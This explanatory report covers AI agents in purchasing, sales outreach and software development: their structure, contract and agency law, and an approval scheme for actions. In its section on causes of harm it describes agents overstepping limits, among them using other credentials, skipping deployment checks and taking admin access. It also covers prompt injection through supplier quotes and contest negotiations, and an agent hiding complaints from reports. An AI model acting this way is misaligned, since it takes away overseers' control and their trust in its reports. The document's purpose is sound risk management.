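# AI agents in purchasing, sales outreach and software development: permissions, human approval and rules on external commitments

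## What business agents do and how they go wrong

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans several steps and uses software tools to reach an assigned goal. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent restocking a warehouse can look up the inventory, write to suppliers, compare their replies and place an order. Firms now use agents to buy from suppliers, write to sales prospects, and change and release software. These actions affect outsiders or systems that customers depend on, so the firm has to decide what the agent may do by itself, which actions need a person's approval, and what the agent may say to its counterparties (the outside people, firms and agents it deals with). To make these decisions well, the firm needs to understand how agents work and how they fail.

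### How widely firms use agents

Agents are still uncommon outside software. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, put agent deployment during 2025 in single-digit percentages across nearly all business functions.

The best official figures cover all kinds of AI, so they give only a rough upper limit on the use of agents. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a US Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26, which about 117,000 businesses answered, roughly a tenth of those approached. About 18% of firms used AI in a business function. Of those, 52% used it in sales and marketing, or about 9% of all US firms, and 41% used it in IT. Sourcing was among the functions where firms were least likely to use it.

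The closest 2026 figures on agent use by business function come from McKinsey, and they call for some caution because the consultancy sells advice on adopting AI. It surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press summary, 10% reported that their organisations were scaling up agents in software engineering, 8% in marketing and sales, and 5% in supply chain or inventory management. Among large organisations, 40% were scaling agents in at least one function, compared with 22% of smaller ones.

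Traces in the code itself suggest much heavier use among programmers. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) examined 12,794 projects started on the code-hosting site GitHub since the end of August 2025. By early April 2026, between 72% and 76% of them showed signs of a coding agent, such as a configuration file for one or a change credited to one. Among older projects, the range was 26% to 33%. The figures count projects, not firms, and many of the new projects are themselves tools for AI agents, which probably raises the figure for new projects.

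### The parts of an agent

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), divides an agent into eight components. Four of them are enough to understand what an agent does. The model is a language model, which reads and writes text. The instructions set out, in plain language, the agent's role and the rules it should follow. Memory holds information from earlier work. Tools connect the model to other software, such as an email account, an order form or a command line.

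These parts run in a loop. Software around the model combines the instructions, the user's request, the contents of memory and the results of earlier steps into one long text. The model reads that text and writes a continuation. If the continuation includes a request to use a tool, such as sending a given message to a given address, the software carries out that action, which is called a tool call. The software then adds the result to the text, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Without tools the model can only write, so the agent can affect the outside world only through tool calls, and a firm can inspect or refuse any of them.

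A firm can set an agent's action-space and its autonomy separately. Action-space is IMDA's term for the range of actions open to the agent, which depends on the systems it can reach and whether it can change them or only read them. Autonomy is how freely the agent chooses among those actions. An agent has little autonomy if it must follow a detailed procedure and a person approves each step, and a lot if it is told to use its own judgement.

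IMDA illustrates the difference between autonomy and range with software agents. An agent that can search and read any file, in any order, to diagnose a fault but can't change anything has high autonomy and a small range. One that can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step, has a large range and low autonomy. An agent that writes and deploys code on its own has high autonomy and a large range.

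In IMDA's scheme, the scope of an agent's actions affects how bad a failure can be, and its autonomy affects how likely a failure is. A firm that only tightens the agent's procedure therefore makes failures rarer but no less severe. Scope is also easy to underestimate. Some agents operate an ordinary computer and browser, clicking and typing as a person would, and can do nearly anything the logged-in user can do, whether or not anyone listed those actions.

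### Three tasks from instruction to outside effect

Suppose a buyer at a furniture maker asks an agent to get quotes for 2,000 cartons to last year's specification and order from the cheapest supplier that can deliver by the 20th. The agent looks up the old order, reads the list of approved suppliers and drafts a request for quotes. It then sends the request to three suppliers, which is the first step that affects anyone outside the firm. The suppliers now know that the furniture maker wants cartons, how many it needs and by when, and their staff spend time working out a price. The agent compares the replies, perhaps presses one supplier for a better price, and issues a purchase order.

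An order is a commitment, a statement or act that an outsider may hold the firm to. It is hard to take back because a contract or sale creates further obligations. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that agents at Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already negotiate supplier deals with binding terms.

In sales outreach, an agent works inside the firm for longer, then contacts many outsiders at once. Suppose a manager asks it to find fifty heads of operations at food distributors and write each a first email about the firm's temperature sensors. The agent searches the customer database and the public web, drops companies that already buy from the firm, ranks the rest and writes fifty drafts. Until the first email is sent, the manager can delete all of this work without any prospect knowing. The agent can move a meeting it booked on the wrong day, but nobody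 can reliably recall an email from a stranger's inbox. If the email mentions a price or a delivery date, the tool call that sends it also makes a commitment, and the agent may do this fifty times before anyone reads a reply.

Fixing a bug usually involves far more activity before anything outside changes. Say a customer complains that the invoice page adds tax twice. The agent reads the complaint, finds the relevant code, reproduces the fault, edits a separate copy of the code and runs the tests. It then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the firm's shared code. Version control, the software that records every change, makes these edits easy to review and reverse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that, for this reason, the company's coding agent can make edits inside the project folder without a separate safety check. The live system,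 which customers use, changes at deployment, when the new code replaces the old on the firm's servers.

That holds only if the agent's working copy is separate from the live system. Anthropic's internal incident log includes a case where an agent attempted migrations (changes to how a database stores its data) on a production database. At a firm in that position, the agent first affects live systems during the task, before anyone has seen a pull request.

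### Four causes of harmful action

Anthropic's engineers distinguish four reasons why an agent might do something harmful. Their examples come from coding, but the causes also apply fairly well to buying and selling.

An overeager agent has the right goal but goes further than the user would have allowed. One agent in the log hit a login error and, instead of asking for permission, began searching configuration files for other credentials. Another, whose deployment had failed an automatic check, tried again with an option that skips the check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later case in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, until an automated check stopped it. The purchasing equivalent is an agent told to collect quotes that also buys, because the best price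 expires at midnight. Anthropic calls this behaviour tricky to catch. There is no hostile reasoning to find, and each step looks like sensible problem-solving.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it gets a fact wrong. It mistakes a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's code branch for its own, and so misjudges how far the damage will spread. A sales agent might mistake a file named "Q3 test" for a list of dummy addresses and then email four thousand real customers. Such errors can grow as later steps build on them. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure and then reorders far too much stock, or too little.

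Honest mistakes and overeager behaviour can overlap. When a user wrote "cancel my job", one agent in Anthropic's log picked the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The agent guessed which job the user meant, and it also overstepped by trying to delete what may have been a colleague's work. Still, the distinction helps a firm decide what to fix. Clearer labels and better records reduce honest mistakes, but they do much less to prevent overeager behaviour, because in those cases the agent often already had the facts right.

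In a prompt injection, an outsider plants text in something the agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. This works because the model receives the firm's rules, the user's request and the body of a stranger's email as text in the same input, and does not reliably distinguish text that has authority to instruct it from text it should only work on. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the cyber-security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn of phishing emails that cause an email-reading agent to download malware, and of web searches that bring planted text into the agent's input.

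Business agents can hardly avoid exposure to prompt injection, because most of their job is reading what outsiders write. A sourcing agent reads suppliers' quotes, a sales agent reads prospects' replies and websites, and a coding agent may read bug reports from anyone. A supplier could hide a line in a quote that tells the agent to rank that quote first. A similar attack has already worked in a contest where MIT-led researchers ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. PYMNTS reports that an entry called "Inject+Voss" used prompt injection to trick opposing agents into revealing their private negotiating positions. A real buyer's agent could be tricked into revealing the highest price the buyer was willing to pay.

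An attacker gains more from an agent that can do more. The five countries' agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one minor tool in its workflow gains the agent's access and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every step.

The remaining cause is a misaligned model, which pursues an aim of its own. In a hypothetical case, a sales agent whose training had left it seeking replies above all else might keep complaints out of its weekly report so that nobody would slow the mailing. Anthropic's engineers wrote about misalignment, "We don't currently see this in practice", but added that the company evaluates every model for it before release. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, however, report that some AI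 systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, including hiding their true capabilities.

The agencies also describe a more ordinary failure, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require reboots. The firm stated its goal badly, and the agent followed it exactly. A firm that judges its agents on a single number, such as meetings booked or discounts won, seems more likely to have this problem than to encounter a model with secret plans.

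Anthropic responds to all four causes by blocking the action. When an agent makes a tool call, the firm often cannot tell whether an odd payment comes from an overeager agent, a misread record or a planted instruction, but a limit on payments works without the firm knowing which.

### Written instructions and enforced limits

The firm can put such a limit in the agent's instructions ("never order more than £5,000 without approval"), or it can set the purchasing system to reject any order above £5,000 from the agent's account unless a manager has approved it.

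The written rule is part of the text the model reads. The model will usually follow it, but other parts of the text can affect whether it does, such as an urgent request from the user, a long record of earlier steps or a line a supplier has planted. An overeager agent may treat last week's approval as covering this week's order. An agent that has mistaken a unit price for a total will break the rule while appearing to keep it. The purchasing system refuses any order above the limit, regardless of what the model has read or misunderstood. IMDA advises firms to enforce human approval through system-level controls where possible, since limits in the prompt "may be bypassed or 'forgotten'". The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may bypass their standing instructions to achieve an objective.

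Enforced limits have gaps too. A cap on each order does not stop an agent from placing two orders of £4,900. A check barely limits an agent that can switch it off, as the deployment with the skipped check shows. A narrow permission also does little if the agent can grant broader ones. In one of the cases Anthropic published in August 2026, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing chose a role with full administrative control over the account.

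Some rules are also hard to express in code. A mail server can hold back a message to an unfamiliar domain, but it can't detect that the message promises delivery by Friday. For rules about what a message says, firms still depend on instructions to the agent and on a person or a second model that reads the message before it goes out.

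## When an agent's words and actions bind the firm

If a firm caps its purchasing agent at $10,000 without telling the supplier, and the agent agrees to a $14,000 order, the supplier receives what looks like an ordinary acceptance. Whether the firm has to pay depends mostly on what the supplier could see and little on the agent's private instructions.

American and English courts read each side's words and conduct as the other side would reasonably have understood them. A contract can therefore form with no person present. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English case about a car-park ticket machine, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner made an offer by making the machine ready for customers, and that a driver accepted by using it. The owner had fixed the terms beforehand, so it hardly mattered that no employee was present. This reasoning is harder to apply to an AI agent, because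 the agent may settle on terms that nobody at the firm chose.

### Contracts made by software

The US Congress addressed part of this problem in the E-SIGN Act of 2000, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated tool used "independently to initiate an action" or to respond to one, with no person reviewing it at the time. That definition covers a simple reordering program and seems to cover a language model with an email account. Under the Act, nobody can escape a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

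Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a buyer can't argue that there is no contract merely because a computer agreed to it, but can still argue that the computer's action was not "legally attributable" to the buyer. Congress did not define that phrase, and the law firm Baker McKenzie reads the omission as leaving courts room to decide when attribution is appropriate.

State law is more detailed. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is a model statute that every state except New York has enacted, with minor variations. It applies when both parties have agreed to deal electronically, and a court can infer that agreement from their conduct. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract between their users even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form a contract.

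Under Section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and a party may prove this in any way, for example by showing that a password check worked. In an example from the drafters' official comments, a company's computer issues a purchase order when stock figures fall within set parameters, and the order counts as the company's own act. The example doesn't cover a computer that orders outside its parameters, which is what a firm with a spending cap worries about.

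The drafters say the missing human intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine". The law firm Proskauer objects that they seem to have assumed the programmer and the user want roughly the same thing, whereas a firm usually rents an agent that another company built. The developer might, for instance, steer purchases towards a preferred shop that offers the user worse value. Proskauer doubts that such a mismatch in aims would shift liability from the user to the developer, but thinks a larger one might raise the question.

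New York has its own electronic-signature statute, which has no express rule on electronic agents. Proskauer thinks courts there might apply E-SIGN or look to UETA for guidance. In every state, ordinary contract law still determines whether the parties reached an agreement and on what terms.

### Who can undo an error

A firm whose agent mistakenly orders ten times too much stock almost certainly can't use UETA's right to undo a mistake. Arizona's version of the provision, *Effect of change or error*, gives that right to an individual who made an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also give prompt notice, take reasonable steps to return what arrived, and not have benefited from it. A firm's agent is not an individual, so the rule doesn't cover the agent's own errors.

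UETA's rule on mistaken orders can work against a firm that deploys agents. Suppose an office manager at a food distributor, ordering from a firm's sales agent, types 1,000 sensors instead of 100. If the agent never shows a summary to confirm, the manager may be able to cancel the order. The rule uses the word "individual" rather than "consumer", so an employee buying for a business arguably qualifies. Asking buyers to confirm each order before it is placed removes most of this risk.

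Under a separate provision on security procedures, if two parties have agreed on a way to detect errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the other would have caught by following it too. For example, a furniture maker and its carton supplier might agree that the supplier will repeat every quantity back before shipping. If a transmission fault turns an order for 100 cartons into 1,000, and the supplier ships without repeating the figure, the furniture maker has a good argument under this provision.

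Both provisions concern an error in a record that occurs "in a transmission between the parties". An agent that misreads its budget and then sends exactly the order it composed has not obviously made that kind of error. The general law of mistake applies instead. American courts usually release a party from a contract because of a one-sided mistake only if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The party must also not have taken on the risk of the mistake.

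### Authority, and whether software can have it

When a human buyer overspends, whether the firm is bound depends on the buyer's authority. Actual authority is the power to bind the firm that the firm has given its representative. Apparent authority is the power that an outsider reasonably infers from the firm's own words or conduct. A head of purchasing with a secret $10,000 limit and a long record of larger orders has no actual authority to spend $14,000. The firm must still honour the order, because the supplier can reasonably infer that authority from the buyer's position and past orders.

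Baker McKenzie suggests that a court applying the same inquiry to an AI agent might look at the permissions, credentials, instructions and system access the firm gave the agent, and at how the firm presented the agent's authority to outsiders. But the law of agency developed around people, and lawyers disagree about whether software can legally be an agent.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, takes the view that a program can't be an agent in the legal sense. A program is an instrument of whoever uses it, and if it malfunctions, even in a way nobody foresaw, the user faces the same consequences as with any other faulty instrument. The comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) similarly say that whoever employs a tool is responsible for the results, since the tool has no will of its own. They add that this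 might change as programs become more autonomous.

Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued for the opposite approach in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). They pointed out that if courts applied agency law to software, a firm could escape a deal that exceeded the software's authority when the other side should have realised this. When the buyer is human, a supplier who loses such a case against the employer can often sue the buyer personally for claiming authority that the buyer didn't have. But software has no legal personality and no money, so the supplier would have nobody else to sue, except perhaps the developer. Courts may therefore be reluctant to release the firm from the deal.

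The firm can owe the $14,000 whether the agent is treated as a tool or as a legal agent. Suppose the supplier has dealt with the firm for years, the firm gave the agent a login to the supplier's ordering portal, and the firm has already paid for several orders of $12,000 to $15,000 made through that login. If the agent is a tool, the firm itself has sent an acceptance, and its undisclosed cap has no effect. If the agent is a legal agent, it lacked actual authority, but the login and the payments gave it apparent authority, which also binds the firm.

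Now suppose that in January the firm wrote to the supplier that any order above $10,000 needs confirmation from a named buyer. Under agency law, the firm isn't bound by an unconfirmed order above that amount, because a supplier who had received the letter couldn't reasonably believe the agent had authority to place it. The tool view probably leads to the same result, because the supplier can't reasonably read an unconfirmed message as the firm's acceptance after receiving the letter.

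Treating an AI agent as a legal agent or as a tool leads to different results when it describes its own authority. Suppose a new supplier asks the AI agent whether it can approve $14,000, and it replies that its limit is $20,000. Under agency law, a representative's own statements can't create apparent authority, so the supplier must point to something the firm did. If the AI agent is only a tool, its reply counts as the firm's own act. The firm would prefer the agency rule, but the Restatement and UETA's comments weigh against applying it here, so the firm shouldn't count on a court doing so. Even under agency law, the supplier could argue that the firm vouched for the AI agent by letting it negotiate from the company's email address.

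A supplier who hid text in a quote to make the agent accept it would be in a much weaker position on either view, since courts don't let a party keep a bargain obtained by deceit. A firm can still lose a good defence if it learns of the unauthorised order and keeps the goods. It will usually then have ratified the order, which means it has adopted the agent's act as its own.

The firm could try to recover the extra $4,000 from the agent's developer. Proskauer considers a similar case in which a user asks for running shoes under $100 and the tool spends £250. It expects courts to look first at the developer's terms of service. Terms for early agent products disclaimed responsibility for what the product did and made the user cover claims arising from it. Unless a firm has negotiated better terms, it should assume that it will bear the loss.

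### Automated trades and chatbot promises

Few courts have ruled on promises made by software. One of the closest decisions to a dispute between two business agents is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the outside price data that its own trading program relied on, and most orders on the exchange disappeared. The exchange then automatically closed some customers' positions by trading with the few orders left. B2C2's program had placed orders at extreme prices, and it sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate.

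Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake, because no one would knowingly trade at such a price. The judges held, four to one, that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2, because Quoine's own terms made completed trades irreversible. On mistake, the majority reasoned that the programs had no knowledge of their own because they were deterministic, meaning that they always gave the same output for the same input. The majority therefore considered what B2C2's programmer had known. He had included the extreme prices as protection in case the market had too few orders, not to exploit somebody's error. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have allowed the reversal, because any reasonable trader who learned of the prices would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

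The decision fits AI agents only in part. A language-model agent can answer the same message differently on different days, and usually no programmer chose the price it offers. The trial judge had left open how courts should treat knowledge when software might be said to have a mind of its own. If courts did extend the majority's test to AI agents, firms whose agents deal with other agents may find it harder to plead mistake. A human salesperson who receives an order for 20,000 cartons from a firm that always buys 2,000 will suspect a slip, and the buyer can then plead mistake. If a sales agent receives that order, there may be no person who suspects the slip, as the plea requires.

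*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerns a chatbot's statement to a customer. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. This was wrong, and a page the chatbot linked to gave the correct rule. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

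Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a remarkable submission. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and that the customer, Moffatt, had reasonably relied on it. He also held that customers need not check one part of a company's website against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

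People often cite *Moffatt* for more than it decided. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, the civil wrong of causing loss by carelessly giving false information. He did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. Air Canada also offered little evidence about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt was a consumer, and a tribunal might expect a professional buyer to check more. Still, the reasoning applies easily to a sales agent that gives a prospect the wrong delivery time, because it doesn't depend on a theory of what the software is.

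A reported dispute in the UK is harder to call. A customer talked a business's chatbot into an 80% discount, and the two sides disagreed over whether the business had to honour it. No court is known to have ruled on the dispute, so it can't be cited as precedent. The customer's best argument is that the business put the chatbot there to deal with customers. The business could reply that it never presented the chatbot as able to set prices, and that a person who has to coax a discount out of a machine knows the seller doesn't intend it. English case law gives the business's argument some support. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller of hare skins mistakenly quoted a price per pound instead of per piece, and the judge refused to enforce the bargain because the buyer must have known about the mistake.

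The Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), drafted by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), confirms that automated systems can form contracts. It treats an automated action as that of the person who used the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. But the other party can't rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this.

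Under that test, the firm with the $10,000 cap probably still owes $14,000, because a supplier would see nothing odd about the order. The customer with the 80% discount probably loses. The rule is based on expectations at the time of the deal, which makes sense for software whose output no programmer set in advance. It doesn't settle how to judge what the other side "knew" when that side is also an agent. A model law also has no force until a country enacts it, and the country may change it first.

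### Blaming the software

In California, Air Canada's argument would now conflict with a statute. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI caused the plaintiff's harm autonomously. Baker McKenzie notes that defendants can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault (the share of blame that belongs to others). A firm whose agent leaked a customer's data could still argue that an attacker who planted instructions was partly to blame. The statute concerns claims of harm, so it applies more clearly to a false statement or a deleted database than to a supplier's claim for the price of goods.

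Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection and competition agency, made a similar argument at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Ferguson said that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" He thought the FTC should use its existing powers before anyone wrote new laws. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, rightly points out that no rule, statute or court ruling backs these remarks. They do show how Ferguson is inclined to interpret the next incident.

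Ferguson's comparison fits an agent that followed its instructions better than an overeager one that did something nobody asked for. He claimed, however, that audit trails have shown supposedly runaway systems following their instructions. Zweifel-Keegan concludes that firms will need tamper-proof logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits applied. In a contract dispute, the same logs would help a firm prove the limits of an agent's actual authority, though they can't show what the supplier believed.

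### Using a website that forbids agents

An agent can also create liability by using a website without the owner's permission. Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on how to navigate. The user's own browser exchanges all the data with Amazon. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the store, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

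Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a federal district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court thought Perplexity probably needed Amazon's authorisation, whatever Amazon's customers had allowed. Stays during the appeal kept the ban from ever taking effect, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026).

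On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the injunction. On 18 August Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, as the legal writer Kit Yona reported. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that Amazon's latest attempt failed on 10 September. The August ruling therefore stands, and the lawsuit goes back to the district court.

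The appeals judges relied on a version of the tool view. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and that word refers to a person. The judges wrote that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). So the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon. The judges stressed that they were not creating a general regime for AI agents, and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, such as tort law.

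This gives firms only limited reassurance. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) emphasises that the outcome depended on the product's design. A purchasing agent that runs on its vendor's servers and contacts a supplier's website directly might fare worse. The judges also noted that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. Breaking such terms can be expensive. The data company hiQ, which collected public data from LinkedIn, won an appeal under the same anti-hacking statute, but a district court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a judgment against hiQ that included $500,000 in damages.

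If the user is the person who accesses the site, a firm that sends an agent to a supplier's site is itself the visitor. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's analysis, asks whether Amazon could now pursue Perplexity's users. *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (MLex, 2026) summarises a brief in which a software industry association that supported Amazon complained of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for its acts. Until courts settle this, the cautious course is to read a supplier's terms before sending an agent to its site, and to ask for written permission where the terms forbid automated access.

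### What the firm controls

A firm can't choose which legal theory a court will apply to software agents, but it controls much of the evidence about what its agent seemed authorized to do. Outsiders infer authority from small details. An agent that signs its emails "Purchasing Manager" and has an unrestricted account on the supplier's portal appears to have authority to buy. If its real task is to collect quotes, the firm can give it a plainer title and ask the supplier to disable ordering on its account. The supplier then has little reason to believe the agent can place orders.

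If the agent does place orders, the firm has to tell the supplier about the agent's limit before the first order arrives. *Moffatt* shows the risk of relying on a correct statement elsewhere on the website. A supplier is much less likely to overlook a short notice in the agent's first message or, better still, a clause in the supply contract. It also helps if the notice comes from a person at the firm, since suppliers may reasonably wonder how far to trust an agent's description of its own limits.

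The sooner a firm corrects an agent's error, the fewer outsiders can hold the firm to it. Suppose that at 9 a.m. a sales agent emails fifty food distributors an offer to sell them sensors at half the intended price. At 10, two of them accept. At 11, the firm notices and withdraws the offer. The two that accepted probably have contracts, unless the price was so low that they must have suspected a mistake. The other forty-eight can no longer accept. If the email had instead contained a false claim about the sensors' accuracy, a correction at 11 would protect the firm against distributors that had not yet acted on the claim, but not against one that had already relied on it by cancelling an order with a competitor. To correct errors this quickly, the firm needs someone who reads what the agent has sent and can retract it without further approval.

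If an agent makes an unauthorised purchase, the firm should object at once and leave the goods unused. If it decides to pay anyway because the supplier is valuable and the sum is small, it should state in writing that the order exceeded the agent's limit and that the payment is an exception. Otherwise the supplier can point to the payment the next time the agent exceeds its limit.

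## Deciding what an agent may do alone

A purchasing agent may look up last year's carton order and issue this year's in a single job. The lookup is unlikely to hurt anyone, but the new order can bind the firm. If the agent does the whole job alone, nobody checks the order, and if a buyer has to approve every step, the buyer spends much of their time approving lookups. It makes more sense to decide how far a person needs to be involved in each action.

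### Five questions about each action

The firm starts by listing what the agent can do through its tools. Each entry should be narrow enough for one set of answers to fit it. "Send email" is too broad, because a reminder to a colleague and an offer to a customer carry very different risks. The firm then asks five questions about each entry:

- How large could the loss be? The firm should picture a bad case and allow for repetition. An agent that makes a £40 mistake can make it four hundred times overnight.
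- Can the firm undo the action? Undoing it means putting everyone affected back where they were, using rights the firm really has. An email asking a supplier to cancel an order undoes nothing unless the supplier agrees.
- Does the action reach or bind an outsider? A manager can tell colleagues to ignore a mistake, but has no such power over a customer.
- Would someone notice an error in time? A prospect will complain about a wrong meeting date. A customer who gets an unnecessary discount has no reason to mention it.
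- Does the agent read untrusted text before acting? Untrusted text is anything an outsider could have written. If the agent reads it, the firm should estimate the loss again, assuming that an opponent chooses the amount, the recipient and the wording.

The answers place the action in one of four classes:

- Act alone: the agent acts, software records it, and somebody looks through a sample later. This suits actions that can do little damage and that the firm can undo at leisure.
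- Act and report: the agent acts and a named person hears about it promptly. This suits actions where an error costs little if someone deals with it soon.
- Act after approval: the action waits at an approval gate, a point it cannot pass until a named person accepts it. This suits actions that could do serious harm before anyone could reverse them, and most actions that bind an outsider.
- Never act: the agent has no means of taking the action, and a person does it instead. This suits actions where one error would cost more than the firm can accept, where an approver could not realistically spot the error, or where the agent would be loosening its own limits.

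If the answers point to different classes, the stricter class is safer. Any unlisted action should at least require approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is necessary.

### Singapore's risk factors and levels of involvement

Singapore's framework for agents has counterparts to most of these questions. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, announced the framework's launch in January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA has since revised it with feedback from more than sixty companies, and published version 1.5 in May, with updates in June.

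IMDA lists four factors, besides the range of an agent's actions, that affect the impact of a failure: how much error the business area tolerates, whether the agent can reach sensitive data, whether it can reach external systems, and how easily the firm can reverse what it does. It lists four factors, besides autonomy, that affect the likelihood of a failure: how complex the task is, how exposed the agent is to external systems, whether an outside company supplies or runs it, and how complex the whole system is, for instance when several agents hand work to one another. External systems affect the impact because the agent can leak data to them or disrupt them, and the likelihood because outsiders can use them to feed the agent planted text.

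The list, which IMDA calls non-exhaustive, leaves out whether anyone would notice an error. That can matter as much as reversibility. If a supplier allows cancellations for two days, a firm that reviews its orders once a month will probably find a mistaken order too late to cancel it.

IMDA also describes four levels of human involvement. At the highest level, a person reviews and approves every action. At the second, the person and the agent work together, and the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as any payment. At the third, the agent needs approval only at failures or critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. At the lowest, it needs no approval, though someone may audit its work afterwards.

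These levels describe a working arrangement as a whole, so they don't specify how to handle each action. If an agent needs approval only at critical steps, someone must still write down which steps are critical. The levels also don't cover actions the agent must never take, or distinguish between reporting an action immediately and auditing it a month later.

### Twelve actions sorted

The placements below suit a mid-sized manufacturer. A bank or a hospital would probably make several of them stricter.

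| Action | Possible loss | Can the firm undo it? | Outsiders | Error noticed in time? | Untrusted text? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing: rank suppliers' quotes | Overpayment | Yes, until it orders | None yet | Only if a buyer sees the quotes | Yes | Act and report |
| Purchasing: ask an approved supplier for a quote | Small | No | Reaches | Usually | No | Act and report |
| Purchasing: issue a purchase order | The order's value | Rarely | Binds | Often not before delivery | Yes | Act after approval |
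| Purchasing: change a supplier's bank details | Every later payment | Rarely, once it pays | Supplier goes unpaid | Often too late | Yes | Never act |
| Sales: research prospects and draft emails | Small | Yes | None yet | Yes, when someone reads the draft | Yes | Act alone |
| Sales: move a meeting at a prospect's request | Small | Yes | Reaches | Yes | Yes | Act and report |
| Sales: send a first email to a stranger | Small, but large in bulk | No | Reaches | Rarely | Yes | Act after approval |
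| Sales: offer a price or delivery date | Large | Not after acceptance | Binds | Sometimes | Yes | Act after approval |
| Software: edit a separate copy of the code and test it | Small | Yes | None | Yes | Often | Act alone |
| Software: open a pull request | Small | Yes | None | Yes, in review | Often | Act and report |
| Software: deploy to the live system | Large | Code yes, data perhaps not | Reaches customers | Sometimes | Often | Act after approval |
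| Software: widen its own access | No clear limit | Not what it did meanwhile | Possibly | Rarely | Often | Never act |

A polite first email to a prospect is the hardest action to classify. It should need approval mainly because the agent sends fifty at a time and has just read fifty unfamiliar websites, any of which could contain text planted to manipulate it. The email also can't be recalled, and IMDA lists "sending communications" among the irreversible actions that may need approval. But irreversibility alone shouldn't decide the matter, because one courteous message with no price in it takes a stranger perhaps a minute to read, and the same rule would require approval for a thank-you note to a supplier. A manager can approve the wording and the recipient list once, then let the agent send the batch. If a prospect writes back to ask whether the sensors work in a freezer, the approved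 wording doesn't cover the answer, so the reply needs its own decision.

A request for a quote cannot be recalled either, but an agent can send one without approval and simply report it. The recipient already deals with the firm and expects such requests, and the agent fills in a fixed form from the firm's own records. If the quantity would reveal an unannounced product, the agent should get approval before sending the request.

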